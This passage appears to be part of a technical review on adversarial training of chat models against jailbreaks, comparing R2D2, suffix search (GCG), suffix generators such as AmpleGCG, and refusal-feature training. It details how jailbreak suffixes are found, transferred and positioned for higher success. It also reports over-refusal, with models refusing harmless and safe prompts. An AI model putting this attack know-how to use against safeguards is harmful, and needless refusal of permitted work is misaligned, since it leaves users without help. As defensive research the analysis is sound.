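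*MIXAT* also tested R2D2 on 40 of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Without an attack, R2D2 refused all 40. PAIR succeeded on 87.5% of them, close to its 90% against Zephyr, and at least one of four attacks succeeded on 95% for both models. The paper concludes that trends are similar across its two sets of requests, but PAIR's success rate against R2D2 was 80 percentage points higher on XSTest than on the other set. R2D2 may have learned to refuse rewritten requests almost only when the originals resemble those in its training pool. It's also possible that XSTest's short, general questions are easier to rewrite into something a judge will accept.

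The best-of-all rate is less sensitive to a single failed attack, because another attack can still succeed on the same request. R2D2 had the same best-of-all rate as PAP-AT, the model trained on persuasive paraphrases alone, but refused far more safe prompts. *MIXAT* estimates that training R2D2 cost $192, more than 20 times as much as PAP-AT. R2D2 was more robust only against GCG and other attacks that PAP-AT handled badly, such as human-written jailbreaks.

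### Robustness and helpfulness during training

The tests so far cover only the finished model, but *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (2026) follows a model through training. The researchers trained their own version of R2D2 from the same Mistral 7B base model for 500 steps and attacked copies saved along the way. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For comparison, they trained a second model on the ordinary chats alone.

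They measured robustness to GCG with a replayed test and an adaptive test, both using 400 HarmBench requests. In the replayed test, they generated suffixes once, from a single source model, and tried them on every saved copy. In the adaptive test, they ran a new search against each of three copies of the R2D2 model. Three annotators also rated answers to 60 harmless prompts, such as writing and coding tasks, without knowing which copy had produced them.

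| | Step 50 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed GCG success | 0% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| Adaptive GCG success | 0% | 41.5% | 61.3% |
| Adaptive AutoDAN success | 0% | 15.8% | 27.0% |
| XSTest safe prompts refused, fully or partly | 100% | 66.4% | 22.8% |
| Harmless prompts with an answer at least partly helpful | 0% | 63.3% | 86.7% |
| Harmless prompts with a fully helpful answer | 0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

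At step 50 no attack worked on the model because it refused everything, including all 60 harmless prompts. The attacks began to work as it started answering ordinary questions again. At step 250 the model would have looked safe on the replayed test alone, but a new search broke it on 41.5% of requests.

R2D2's losses may explain this sequence. Once the model refuses every prompt in the pool, the away and toward losses shrink, and the chat loss pushes the model back toward answering. The short searches during training may then miss the weaknesses that reappear. The researchers did not test this explanation.

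Some protection remained at the end. At step 500, replayed suffixes worked on 57.8% of requests against the chat-only model and 25.0% against R2D2. On StrongREJECT, which scores how much useful harmful information an answer contains, the chat-only model scored 0.465 and R2D2 scored 0.264 (lower is safer). But the researchers did not run a new search against the chat-only model, so these results don't show how large the gap would be against an adaptive attacker. The adaptive attack's 61.3% success rate against R2D2 is already higher than the replayed attack's 57.8% against the chat-only model. The chat-only model refused 7.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, fewer than R2D2, and gave at least partly helpful answers to all 60 harmless prompts.

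The 61.3% does not apply to the model that Mazeika and colleagues released. They also ran GCG directly against their model, and it succeeded only 5.5% of the time, so using an adaptive attack can't explain the difference. The 2026 version differs from theirs in several ways, any of which might have weakened the defence. It trained only added weights, gave the away and toward losses half the weight of the chat loss, applied the away loss to each token of the target string, and switched that loss off for any token whose probability fell below about 0.7%.

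Over-refusal doesn't explain the difference either. The released model failed to comply with 66.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, the same rate as the new run at step 250, although the two papers may count partial refusals differently. GCG succeeded on 41.5% of requests at that step and almost never against the released model. Two versions of R2D2 can therefore be similarly unhelpful on safe prompts but differ widely in robustness. The study covers one base model and one random seed, so it can't show how often a new run would turn out like this.

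The researchers also tested whether they could restore robustness without losing helpfulness. They chose three directions that separate harmful prompts from safe ones and removed them from one layer's activations while the step-500 model was answering. The success rate of replayed GCG attacks fell from 25% to 0%, but refusals on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 22.8% to 96.8%, and the share of fully helpful answers fell from 25% to 3.3%. Removing only one direction lowered GCG success to 0.3%, raised refusals to 36.4%, and lowered fully helpful answers to 16.7%. The model may refuse more safe prompts because it loses some of the information it uses to tell them from harmful ones.

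## How can attack search be made cheaper?

The number of forward passes that suffix search takes is roughly

$$\text{passes} = N \times T \times (B+1)$$

where $N$ is the number of suffixes the trainer needs, $T$ is the number of search steps per suffix, and $B$ is the number of candidates measured per step. The extra 1 is the pass that computes the gradient. R2D2's pool reduces $T$, from the usual 500 steps to five each time the trainer draws an attack prompt. Other methods start the search from a better suffix, measure fewer candidates, reuse old suffixes, or have a language model write them. Some skip the text search and change the model's internal numbers directly. Each saving can also weaken the attack.

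### Starting from a better suffix

*Adversarial Tuning* (Liu, Xu and Liu, 2024) shortens each search by starting from a suffix already optimized on similar requests. The method clusters harmful requests by their embeddings and runs a GCG search for one shared suffix on a few requests from each cluster. After several token changes, a judge checks whether the new suffix jailbreaks the model on more requests from a separate set, and the search keeps the changes only if it does. Each request then gets its own search, starting from its cluster's suffix.

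GCG took an average of 313 steps from scratch, 92 from a single universal suffix, and 20 from the suffix for the request's cluster. At 2.4 seconds per step on an A100, the individual searches for all 468 training requests would take about 98 GPU-hours from scratch and 6.4 from the cluster suffixes. The 6.4 hours probably exclude the shared searches that produce the cluster suffixes. The printed algorithm repeats those shared searches for every request, which is probably an error because it would cancel the time saved. *MIXAT* describes the method as refining only a subset of its precomputed suffixes, but the published algorithm refines one for every request.

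Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the speed-up. If every step lowers the loss by the same amount, the better starting point shortens the search by a factor of

$$\frac{L_0 - L_{\min}}{L_u - L_{\min}}$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of an ordinary starting suffix, $L_u$ is the loss of the shared one, and $L_{\min}$ is the lowest loss the search can reach. By this formula, going from 313 steps to 20 would mean that the cluster suffix starts about 94% of the way to the minimum. But the proof assumes smooth gradient descent, while GCG swaps whole tokens and often makes slower progress as the loss falls. A good starting suffix may therefore save mostly the easy early steps.

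The method of Liu and colleagues is weaker because it searches for suffixes only against the original model. After fine-tuning on those suffixes, they attack the updated model in a second round, but with fluent prompts written by language models, so the suffixes in the training set stay the same. They don't report how many steps a search from the cluster suffixes would take against the updated model, where those suffixes may no longer be good starting points.

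Their robustness tests give limited evidence on suffix attacks. Before training, GCG got Vicuna-13B to give answers that a GPT judge rated harmful on 15.4% of 52 test requests. After training, it succeeded on none. Against the undefended Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on only one of the 52, so training had almost no room to improve the model's robustness. Mazeika and colleagues had measured a GCG success rate of about 32% on the same Llama model with different requests, which suggests that the attack in these tests was weaker. The results on fluent attacks are more informative, with AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna-13B falling from 92.3% to 0%.

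### Reusing suffixes on other requests and models

A suffix that works on many requests needs only one search. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied when this happens. For each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, they ran GCG with 100 different random seeds on each of 100 harmful requests, then tried the resulting 10,000 suffixes on the other requests.

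Some requests could be broken with many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix sometimes failed on the request it was made for but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between two requests poorly predicted whether a suffix would transfer between them, explaining at most 4.8% of the variation in success in the statistical model.

This makes it less clear why Liu and colleagues' clusters help, since the method groups requests by similarity. Both results can be right, because a suffix that fails on a new request may still be a good place to start a search. The clusters may also help simply by providing several starting suffixes that a judge has tested on other requests. Comparing the clusters with the same number of random groups would show whether similarity matters.

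Ball and colleagues found a better predictor of transfer. They computed each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and measured how far each suffix moved a prompt away from refusal along that direction. Suffixes that moved prompts further transferred more successfully on all four models. With the other measured features at their averages, moving a prompt one standard deviation further multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen 2.5 and 37 on Llama 2, but by only about 3 on Llama 3.2.

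The researchers used this finding to change GCG's loss so that it also rewards moving away from refusal. On Llama 3.2, this raised the share of suffix and request pairs that succeeded from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting. Transfer is still rare, since a trainer drawing suffixes at random would have to try about 47 to find one that works on a given request, down from about 72.

Suffixes transfer better if the search covers several requests from the start. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, optimized a suffix for 25 requests at once and saved the best suffix from every step. Using 257 saved suffixes, they broke Llama 2 7B on 94 of 100 new requests after a six-hour search. Running a separate search for each request took 122 hours and broke 16, even when they kept every candidate. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the test set included 56 requests that separate searches had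 already failed to break. The success rates may also be too high, because one of the two judges often counted harmless answers as harmful. Even so, a few hours of shared search can supply a varied initial pool of suffixes for training.

Ball and colleagues found that suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 transferred better to the less robust Qwen model than Qwen suffixes did to Llama. This is a problem for a trainer who wants to reuse old suffixes, because adversarial training makes the model more robust than it was when the suffixes were found.

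*MIXAT* shows that old suffixes can fail on models that a new search can still break. Suffixes optimized against the undefended Zephyr-7B failed on all 40 requests against both R2D2 and *MIXAT*'s own trained Zephyr model, while new GCG searches succeeded on 2.5% and 12.5% of requests, respectively. On a Llama3-8B model trained with the same method, suffixes from three versions of Zephyr all failed, while a new search succeeded on 22.5% of requests. A trainer who only reused suffixes would therefore have no examples of the remaining weaknesses.

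Attack prompts can still be useful for training a different model that has not yet learned to resist them. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven other models on prompts they had generated against Llama 2 7B. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 84.6% to 3.9% on Vicuna-13B and from 11.5% to 0% on Llama 2 70B. Searching for new attacks on the 70B model would have taken about ten times as much computation per pass as on the 7B model. However, AutoDAN writes fluent text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the other models became resistant to new suffixes.

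### Making each search step cheaper

Nearly all the computation in a GCG step goes into measuring the loss of 512 candidates, so measuring only 64 would cut the step's computation almost eightfold. The smaller batch is less likely to contain a swap that lowers the loss. If 0.5% of the shortlisted swaps lower it, a random batch of 512 contains at least one of them about 92% of the time, and a batch of 64 about 27% of the time.

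In this invented example, the smaller batch finds an improvement about once every 237 forward passes, compared with once every 556 for the larger batch. But the larger batch often contains several useful swaps, and the search can pick the best one, so each successful step makes more progress. Smaller batches are most attractive early in training, when many swaps work. Once the model is robust and useful swaps are rare, a search with smaller batches is more likely to return a suffix that the model already refuses.

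A smaller language model can also screen the candidates. Suppose it takes a tenth of the computation of the target model. If it ranks all 512 candidates and the target evaluates only the best 64, a step takes about as much computation as 115 target passes, less than a quarter of what evaluating all 512 on the target would take. The search keeps most of its strength if the two models rank swaps similarly. If their rankings are unrelated, the result is no better than choosing 64 candidates at random.

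The small model's agreement with the target is likely to change during training. As the target learns to resist suffixes, the small model's rankings may gradually become less useful unless the trainer updates it too. Ball and colleagues' results on transfer give a reason to expect this, although they measured whether finished suffixes worked, not how two models rank single swaps.

Better use of the gradient can also reduce compute. Faster-GCG penalizes distant tokens to improve the shortlist, so that the search needs fewer steps or candidates. Replacing the gradient with a prediction saves little compute unless the trainer also evaluates a smaller batch of candidates.

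### Training a model to write suffixes

GCG normally discards almost all the candidate suffixes it evaluates. Liao and Sun kept every candidate from each search and tested them all on 30 requests. This raised the share of requests they could break on Llama 2 7B from 20% to 77%, with an average of about 12,300 distinct working suffixes per broken request. Some working suffixes had a higher loss than suffixes that failed. When a suffix with a low average loss failed, the first token of the target string was often still unlikely, so the model began with a refusal and continued from there.

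A trainer can save time by choosing suffixes by their loss instead of generating and judging full answers, but some of the chosen suffixes may not work. Checking the probability of the first target token separately would catch many of these failures without generating an answer.

Liao and Sun trained AmpleGCG, a version of Llama 2 7B, to write suffixes for a given harmful request. They trained it on suffixes that the search had found for 318 requests and that worked on both Llama 2 and Vicuna. AmpleGCG writes 200 suffixes for a new request in about 4 seconds. For 99 of the 100 test requests, at least one of the 200 suffixes jailbroke Llama 2.

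The 4 seconds don't include the searches that produced the training data. If those took as long per request as the 122-hour test, collecting suffixes for the initial 445 requests would take about 543 hours. That is more than four times R2D2's 128 GPU-hours, if the hardware was similar. Searching against Vicuna and training the generator would add to this.

Using such a generator inside adversarial training would require several steps:

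1. Run GCG against the starting model and train the generator on the suffixes that work.
2. Before each weight update, have the generator write suffixes for the requests in the batch.
3. Measure the target string's probability after each suffix and train on the strongest.
4. When most of the suffixes stop working, find new ones that work and train the generator again.

The second and third steps take little compute. Measuring 200 suffixes takes 200 forward passes, or about one second at GCG's usual speed, so producing an attack prompt would take about 5 seconds in total. With eight prompts per update and 500 updates, that is 5.5 GPU-hours. The GPU would also need memory for a second 7-billion-parameter model. Liao and Sun choose the outputs with a form of beam search that gives the same suffixes for the same request every time, so a trainer would have to add randomness or update the generator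 to get new ones.

Retraining the generator is the hard part. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a stronger generator on about 100 times as many suffixes, selected by a stricter judge. They tested it on a Llama 2 model hardened with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal activations associated with harmful answers. With 200 suffixes per request, the generator failed to jailbreak the model on any of the 100 test requests. On a larger set of 520, it succeeded on 10, with 65 working suffixes in total.

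The generator had learned from attacks on the original Llama 2, so these low numbers don't show how well a retrained generator or a new GCG search would do. But the old generator would provide little data for its own retraining. It found 65 working suffixes in roughly 104,000 attempts, whereas the original AmpleGCG was trained on about 200 suffixes for each of 318 requests. A trainer would probably have to go back to GCG for more, though starting from the 65 would save some steps. Of the 65, 43 were not in the generator's training data, so it can find some weaknesses that the original search missed.

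In *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*, Sun, Liu and colleagues train a suffix-writing model through repeated rounds of self-tuning. They report that producing suffixes this way takes much less compute. This could reduce the need for GCG data at the retraining step, provided the model still produces some working suffixes.

Kumar and colleagues argue that adversarial training must be large-scale to be effective and therefore needs fast attack generators, but their own experiments only attack models that are already trained. Meta's MART comes closer to using a generator for adversarial training because it alternates between training an attacker model and training its target, though its attacker writes ordinary text instead of optimized suffixes.

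### Replacing the search with an internal change

Continuous perturbations avoid measuring token swaps, but they still take several gradient steps per prompt. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, remove the search completely. They use the same refusal direction that Ball and colleagues measured, and call it the refusal feature. For each harmful prompt in a batch, they change the activations $h$ to

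$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h + \bar{r}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is a vector of length 1 along the refusal direction and $\bar{r}$ is the average component of harmless prompts in that direction. The middle term removes the signal that marks the prompt as harmful, and the last term replaces it with the value typical of a harmless prompt. The model then has to learn to refuse using whatever other information it has. The trainer recalculates the direction from random harmful and harmless prompts as the weights change, which takes a few ordinary forward passes for each batch.

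The method depends on real attacks working in roughly the way its training simulates. Yu and colleagues tested this with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks on three models. All four attacks moved the activations in a direction similar to the simulated one. When the researchers restored the refusal signal to its usual level for harmful prompts, the attacks almost completely stopped working. This shows that the attacks depended on suppressing the signal, which the similarity between directions could not show by itself.

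However, these attacks targeted models that had not yet gone through the training. A model that has learned to refuse without the signal may have other weaknesses, and training that only removes the signal won't search for them. Ball and colleagues' results also suggest that one direction isn't the whole explanation. On Llama 3.2, the features they measured, including changes in other directions, together explained only 19% of the variation in whether suffixes transferred.

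### Comparing the costs

The table compares search computation and total training costs. "Mixed training" is *MIXAT*'s method of adding continuous perturbations to persuasive paraphrases. The dollar estimates come from the same paper. The pass counts assume 512 candidates per GCG step and ten gradient steps for continuous perturbations.

| Training method | Model | Search passes per attack prompt | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | Estimated cost |
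|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Mistral 7B | 2,565 forward, 5 backward | 8 A100s, 16 h | 128 | $192 |
| Embedding-space | Zephyr-7B | 10 forward, 10 backward | 2 A100s, 6 h 40 min | 13.3 | $20 |
| Embedding-space | Llama3-8B | 10 forward, 10 backward | 3 A100s, 7 h 10 min | 21.5 | $32 |
| Refusal-feature | Llama-3-8B | none | – | – | – |
| Mixed | Zephyr-7B | 10 forward, 10 backward | 2 A100s, 4 h | 8.0 | $11 |
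| Mixed | Zephyr-7B | 10 forward, 10 backward | 1 H200, 2 h 5 min | 2.1 | $11 |
| Mixed, with GCG | Zephyr-7B | 51,300 more forward for 1 prompt in 10 | 1 H200, 16 h | 16.0 | $80 |
| Mixed | Llama3-8B | 10 forward, 10 backward | 1 H200, 1 h 40 min | 1.7 | $8 |
| Mixed, with GCG | Llama3-8B | 51,300 more forward for 1 prompt in 10 | 1 H200, 12 h 50 min | 12.8 | $64 |

GPU-hours are comparable only on the same hardware. Mixed training of Zephyr took 8 GPU-hours on A100s but about 2 on the newer H200, for nearly the same estimated cost. R2D2's 128 GPU-hours also included teaching a base model to hold a conversation, while the other runs started from models that could already do so.

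R2D2 used about ten times as much GPU time as embedding-space training of Zephyr. The CAPO paper's ratio of 299 is much larger, partly because of the R2D2 settings it assumes and partly because it counts all passes equally, even though passes that only evaluate a candidate need no gradient and can run in large batches.

Mixed training is cheaper than embedding-space training because it takes 300 weight updates instead of 760, even though each update on Zephyr takes 48 seconds instead of 32. The estimated costs include fees for the outside model that writes the paraphrases.

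*MIXAT* reports that GCG increases compute eightfold in one place and fivefold in another. The measured times for both small models give a ratio of 7.7. The extra time produces few suffixes, since only 10% of the attack prompts include one and each search runs for 100 steps. If an H200 takes about 1.2 seconds per step, the extra 14 hours on Zephyr cover roughly 400 searches. On Llama3-8B, the suffixes were enough to reduce GCG's success rate from 22.5% to 2.5%.

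None of these figures includes the compute needed to test the model. *MIXAT* estimates that running GCG on 240 requests would take six days on one A100, or 144 GPU-hours, for each model tested. That is more than R2D2's entire training run. The paper tests GCG on 40 requests instead, which at the same rate takes 24 GPU-hours, three times as long as mixed training of Zephyr on the same type of GPU.

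## Does training on short suffixes protect against longer or differently placed ones?

In the main study of suffix length, models trained on 20-token suffixes resisted suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Changing the position of the adversarial tokens is a bigger problem for the defender. Classifiers trained only on adversarial tokens at the end of the input gained little protection against those at the start.

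### Why length matters

A longer suffix gives the attacker more strings to choose from. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, the number of possible strings rises from about $10^{90}$ at 20 tokens to $10^{541}$ at 120. *LARGO* (2025) reports that the success rate of its attack on Llama 2 7B rose from 13% with 50-token suffixes to 65% with 300-token suffixes.

Longer suffixes help an attacker only if the search can make use of the extra tokens. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) ran a random search for 1,000 iterations against Gemma-7B and found that suffixes of about 25 tokens worked best. Longer ones made a compliant opening to the response less likely on average, and 60 tokens gave the lowest success rate. Short suffixes may also be better for attacking a model whose weights the attacker can't see. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*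 (2026), suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the model used for the search, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

Training against longer suffixes takes more time. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Vicuna-7B in 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50. These times understate the difference, because every search ran for 150 steps regardless of suffix length, which allows 30 token changes per position in a 5-token suffix but only three in a 50-token one.

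### The square-root argument

Fu and colleagues argue that the length of the suffixes used in training needs to grow only with the square root of the length of the attack suffixes. They prove a result for a one-layer transformer that solves a simple prediction task, because a chat model is too complicated to analyse exactly.

Each prompt in the task contains $N$ worked examples. An example is a list of $d$ numbers, $x_i$, with a label $y_i = w^{\top}x_i$. The hidden weights $w$ stay the same within a prompt but differ between prompts. The prompt ends with a new list of numbers, and the model has to predict its label from the examples.

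The attacker adds $M$ examples after the original ones and shifts each added example's input vector by a distance of up to $\epsilon$, without changing its label. The attacker chooses the shifts to make the prediction as wrong as possible. The added examples represent the tokens of a suffix, and the limit on each shift represents the limited vocabulary.

The model trains against attacks with $M_{\text{train}}$ added examples and then faces attacks with $M_{\text{test}}$. The worst shifts are hard to calculate, so Fu and colleagues replace the training loss with a simpler expression that is never smaller, and find the weights that minimize it. For those weights, they prove that

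$$\text{error} \;\le\; O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\cdot\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where the error is half the squared difference between the predicted and true labels, averaged over prompts, and $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. Only the last term depends on the two lengths.

$M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ have different powers because adversarial training makes the model rely less on the examples. When the training attack is strong, this reliance is proportional to $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$. The attacker can shift the prediction by an amount proportional to $M_{\text{test}}$ times the reliance, so the squared shift is proportional to $M_{\text{test}}^2/M_{\text{train}}^4$.

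Suppose a model trains against 10 added examples and is then attacked with 30. The ratio is $900/10{,}000 = 0.09$. If the attacker quadruples the length to 120, the ratio rises sixteenfold, to 1.44. Doubling the training length to 20 brings it back to $14{,}400/160{,}000 = 0.09$.

This is a loose upper limit on the error. Its first term is at least twice the average squared label, whereas a model that ignores the prompt and always predicts zero, the equivalent of a chat model that refuses everything, has an error of half the average squared label. The limit is therefore at least four times that model's error. The theorem shows how the limit changes with length, but it can't show that the trained model is still useful.

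The proof also relies on several assumptions:

- The model has a single attention layer with no nonlinear steps. Its weights start small and in a particular symmetric form, and training continues forever in infinitely small steps.
- The inputs follow a normal distribution with bounded variance, and the labels are exact linear functions of them.
- Both suffix lengths are at most a fixed multiple of $N$, the length of the original prompt.
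- The allowed shift $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.
- The attacker wants any wrong answer, whereas a jailbreak needs a particular kind of answer.

The assumption about length matters most for chat models. In the theory, an attack's strength depends on $M/(N+M)$, the share of the prompt that the attacker controls. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) similarly found, in experiments on the same kind of task, that longer prompts made the model more robust if the number of attacked tokens stayed the same, but not if their share did.

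Many harmful requests in these tests are a single sentence, so a 120-token suffix can be several times longer than the request. The suffix's share of the prompt is then close to 1, so in the theory a longer suffix makes the attack only slightly stronger. The square-root rule describes suffixes that are short compared with the prompt, so it may not apply to the longest ones in the experiments.

### Testing the rule on chat models

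Fu and colleagues trained five chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained each model in a separate run for each suffix length, using 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. A run had 125 weight updates, each on 8 attack prompts and 56 ordinary ones. The training used a "toward" term and a retain loss but no "away" term. Each search measured 64 candidates per step, so finding one suffix took about 4% of the computation of a standard GCG search.

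They then attacked the models on 100 harmful requests with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. An attack counted as successful if at least one of ten sampled answers was harmful. Training on 20-token suffixes cut success rates by at least 30% at every test length. After this training, GCG succeeded on 6% to 11% of requests against Mistral and 1% to 8% against Llama 3, and its success rate did not clearly increase with longer suffixes.

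A further test on Vicuna-13B shows what happens when the training suffixes are too short. The table gives GCG's success rate in percent.

| Attack length in tokens | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix training | 92 | 94 | 99 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| Trained on 5 tokens | 11 | 19 | 30 | 53 | 55 | 67 | 70 | 68 |
| Trained on 20 tokens | 12 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

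The model trained on 5-token suffixes resisted attacks of that length but did badly against long ones. The model trained on 20-token suffixes resisted attacks of every length. Under the square-root rule, training on suffixes four times longer should protect about equally well against attacks sixteen times longer. The results are consistent with this, since 5-token attacks succeeded on 11% of requests against the 5-token model and 80-token attacks succeeded on 6% against the 20-token model.

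Fu and colleagues test the rule by correlating the success rate with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, and for GCG the correlation was above 0.7 on all five models. However, any ratio that rises with the attack length and falls with the training length would probably correlate with success. Across the 16 results for the two trained models in the table, the correlation is 0.97 with the square-root ratio, 0.90 with the plain ratio $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$, and 0.78 with $1/M_{\text{train}}$ alone. The square root fits best, but 16 results from one base model are weak evidence for a particular exponent. The fit also depends on the success rate levelling off near 70% for the model trained on 5 tokens, which could have another cause.

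One possible cause is the attacker's search budget. The theory assumes that the attacker finds the worst possible shifts, but Fu and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps at every length. This allows 100 changes per position in a 5-token suffix and about four in a 120-token one. The long attacks still broke the undefended model almost every time, but breaking a robust model usually takes a longer search. With more steps, 120-token attacks might have succeeded more often against the model trained on 20 tokens. They also tested only 64 candidates per step in these tests, an eighth of the standard number.

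The rule held less consistently for suffix attacks that were not part of training. The success rate of BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time without gradients, followed the square-root ratio on some models but not clearly on Llama 3. AmpleGCG's suffix generator and a different method also called AutoDAN almost never worked after training, so their success rates were too low to vary much with length. When Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna and Qwen2.5 on BEAST suffixes instead, the success rates of both BEAST and GCG followed the ratio closely.

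### Moving the tokens

These suffix attacks put their tokens at the end of the prompt. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on 100 harmful requests with the tokens either at the end or at the start. They also moved the optimized tokens to the other end and counted the requests for which the attack worked in at least one position. The table gives success rates in percent.

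| Model | Optimized and tested at the end | Optimized at the end, tested at both | Optimized and tested at the start | Optimized at the start, tested at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11 | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45 | 46 | 60 | 61 |
| Mistral-7B | 94 | 94 | 71 | 80 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 41 | 35 | 36 |
| Vicuna-7B | 91 | 97 | 83 | 99 |

Attacks worked better at the start of the prompt on Qwen2.5 and at the end on Mistral. Moving finished suffixes to the start raised the attack success rate by only 0 to 6 percentage points, so the main risk is an attacker running a new search at a different position. Moving tokens mattered much more when Eddoubi and colleagues reused suffixes optimized on Llama 2 to attack Vicuna. They broke Vicuna on 24% of requests with the suffixes at the end of the prompt, and on 73% when they also tried the start.

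The middle of the prompt may be vulnerable too. In a small pilot on Llama 2 7B Chat, *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that the end was not the most vulnerable position for any of the 50 harmful requests tested. But a request has a dozen or more possible positions, so the end would seldom be the most vulnerable even if position made no difference.

Eddoubi and colleagues showed that an attacker can put the tokens somewhere other than the end of the prompt, but they did not test how well suffix training protects against this. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using classifiers, including spam filters, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They trained each classifier on inputs with GCG tokens at the end, generating new attacks in every round, and then attacked it with the tokens elsewhere.

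When the attack tokens were 90% of the way through the input, the larger classifiers kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens were at the start, no classifier of any size was reliably protected. In the main test, Howe and colleagues used only one random seed for the start-of-input attack, but they report similar results for other tasks and models.

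A chat model might behave differently, since it has to generate a refusal instead of choosing a label. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* reports some encouraging results, though also for classifiers. In its tests, a defence that trains on changes to the model's internal activations near the end of the input still helped against tokens placed at the start or in the middle.

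A trainer could place the attack tokens at a random position in each attack prompt, although neither Eddoubi and colleagues nor Howe and colleagues tried this. Training would be slower, because the model can process the request once and reuse the result for every candidate only when the tokens come last. When they come first, it has to process the whole prompt again for each candidate. Howe and colleagues ran only one seed for this reason.

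### Attacks that are not token strings

Fu and colleagues also ran two attacks that write ordinary text, on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Training on suffixes made one of them, PAIR, less successful on both models, but longer suffixes did not steadily improve the protection. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, compared with 42% after training on 20 tokens and 55% after 50. On Qwen2.5, it fell from 71% to between 17% and 26%.

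DeepInception, which uses a fixed role-play prompt, failed completely against both models once they had been trained on 20-token suffixes. The models may have learned to refuse unusual prompts more often, whether or not the request was harmful. Fu and colleagues checked usefulness with AlpacaEval, and the trained models did at least about as well as an older OpenAI model. Like MT-Bench in the R2D2 tests, AlpacaEval would miss most over-refusal, including refusals of harmless role-play.

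Neither Fu and colleagues nor Eddoubi and colleagues tested the much longer jailbreaks that people can write without optimizing any tokens. One of these, many-shot jailbreaking, fills the prompt with examples of a model behaving badly, and Howe and colleagues note that it works better as the prompt gets longer. Fu and colleagues cite it as a reason to study length, but their longest suffix is 120 tokens and contains no such examples.

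## Which attack prompts should the model be trained on?

Training on suffixes protects mainly against suffixes, and training on paraphrases protects mainly against other fluent text. Hu and colleagues attribute gaps like these to two errors. The search for attacks may miss the worst version of a request that is in the training set, or the training set may leave out whole ways of phrasing a request, which a more thorough search would not fix.

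### Two ways to miss an attack

Hu and colleagues define the robust loss of a prompt as its loss after the worst allowed change:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,\hat{y};\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,\hat{y})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ is a harmful answer to it, $\delta$ is a change to the prompt's embeddings, $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, and $L$ rises as the model becomes more likely to comply. The population robust risk is the average of this loss over $q$, the distribution of prompts and harmful answers in natural language. The empirical robust risk is the average over the $n$ examples in the training set:

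$$R_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat{y})\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,\hat{y};\theta)\big] \qquad\qquad R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{\text{rob}}(x_i,\hat{y}_i;\theta)$$

The trainer can't measure even the empirical risk exactly, because the search may return a change that isn't the worst one. If $R_{\text{found}}$ is the average loss at the changes the search does find, then

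$$R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{found}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{coverage error}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}} - R_{\text{found}})}_{\text{search error}}$$

If a prompt requests an email that impersonates a bank, a weak search may miss a small change that makes the model comply, but a search with more steps would probably find it. No search within $\Delta$ can reach a translation of the prompt into a less common language. The model will resist the translation only if the training set contains something similar or if its refusals happen to generalize.

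Hu and colleagues link each of the two errors to a different kind of attack. A model-specific prompt, such as a GCG suffix, exploits the quirks of one model's weights and rarely works on others. A data-specific prompt is natural text that would plausibly come before a harmful answer. Models learn from much the same text, so a data-specific prompt tends to work on many of them.

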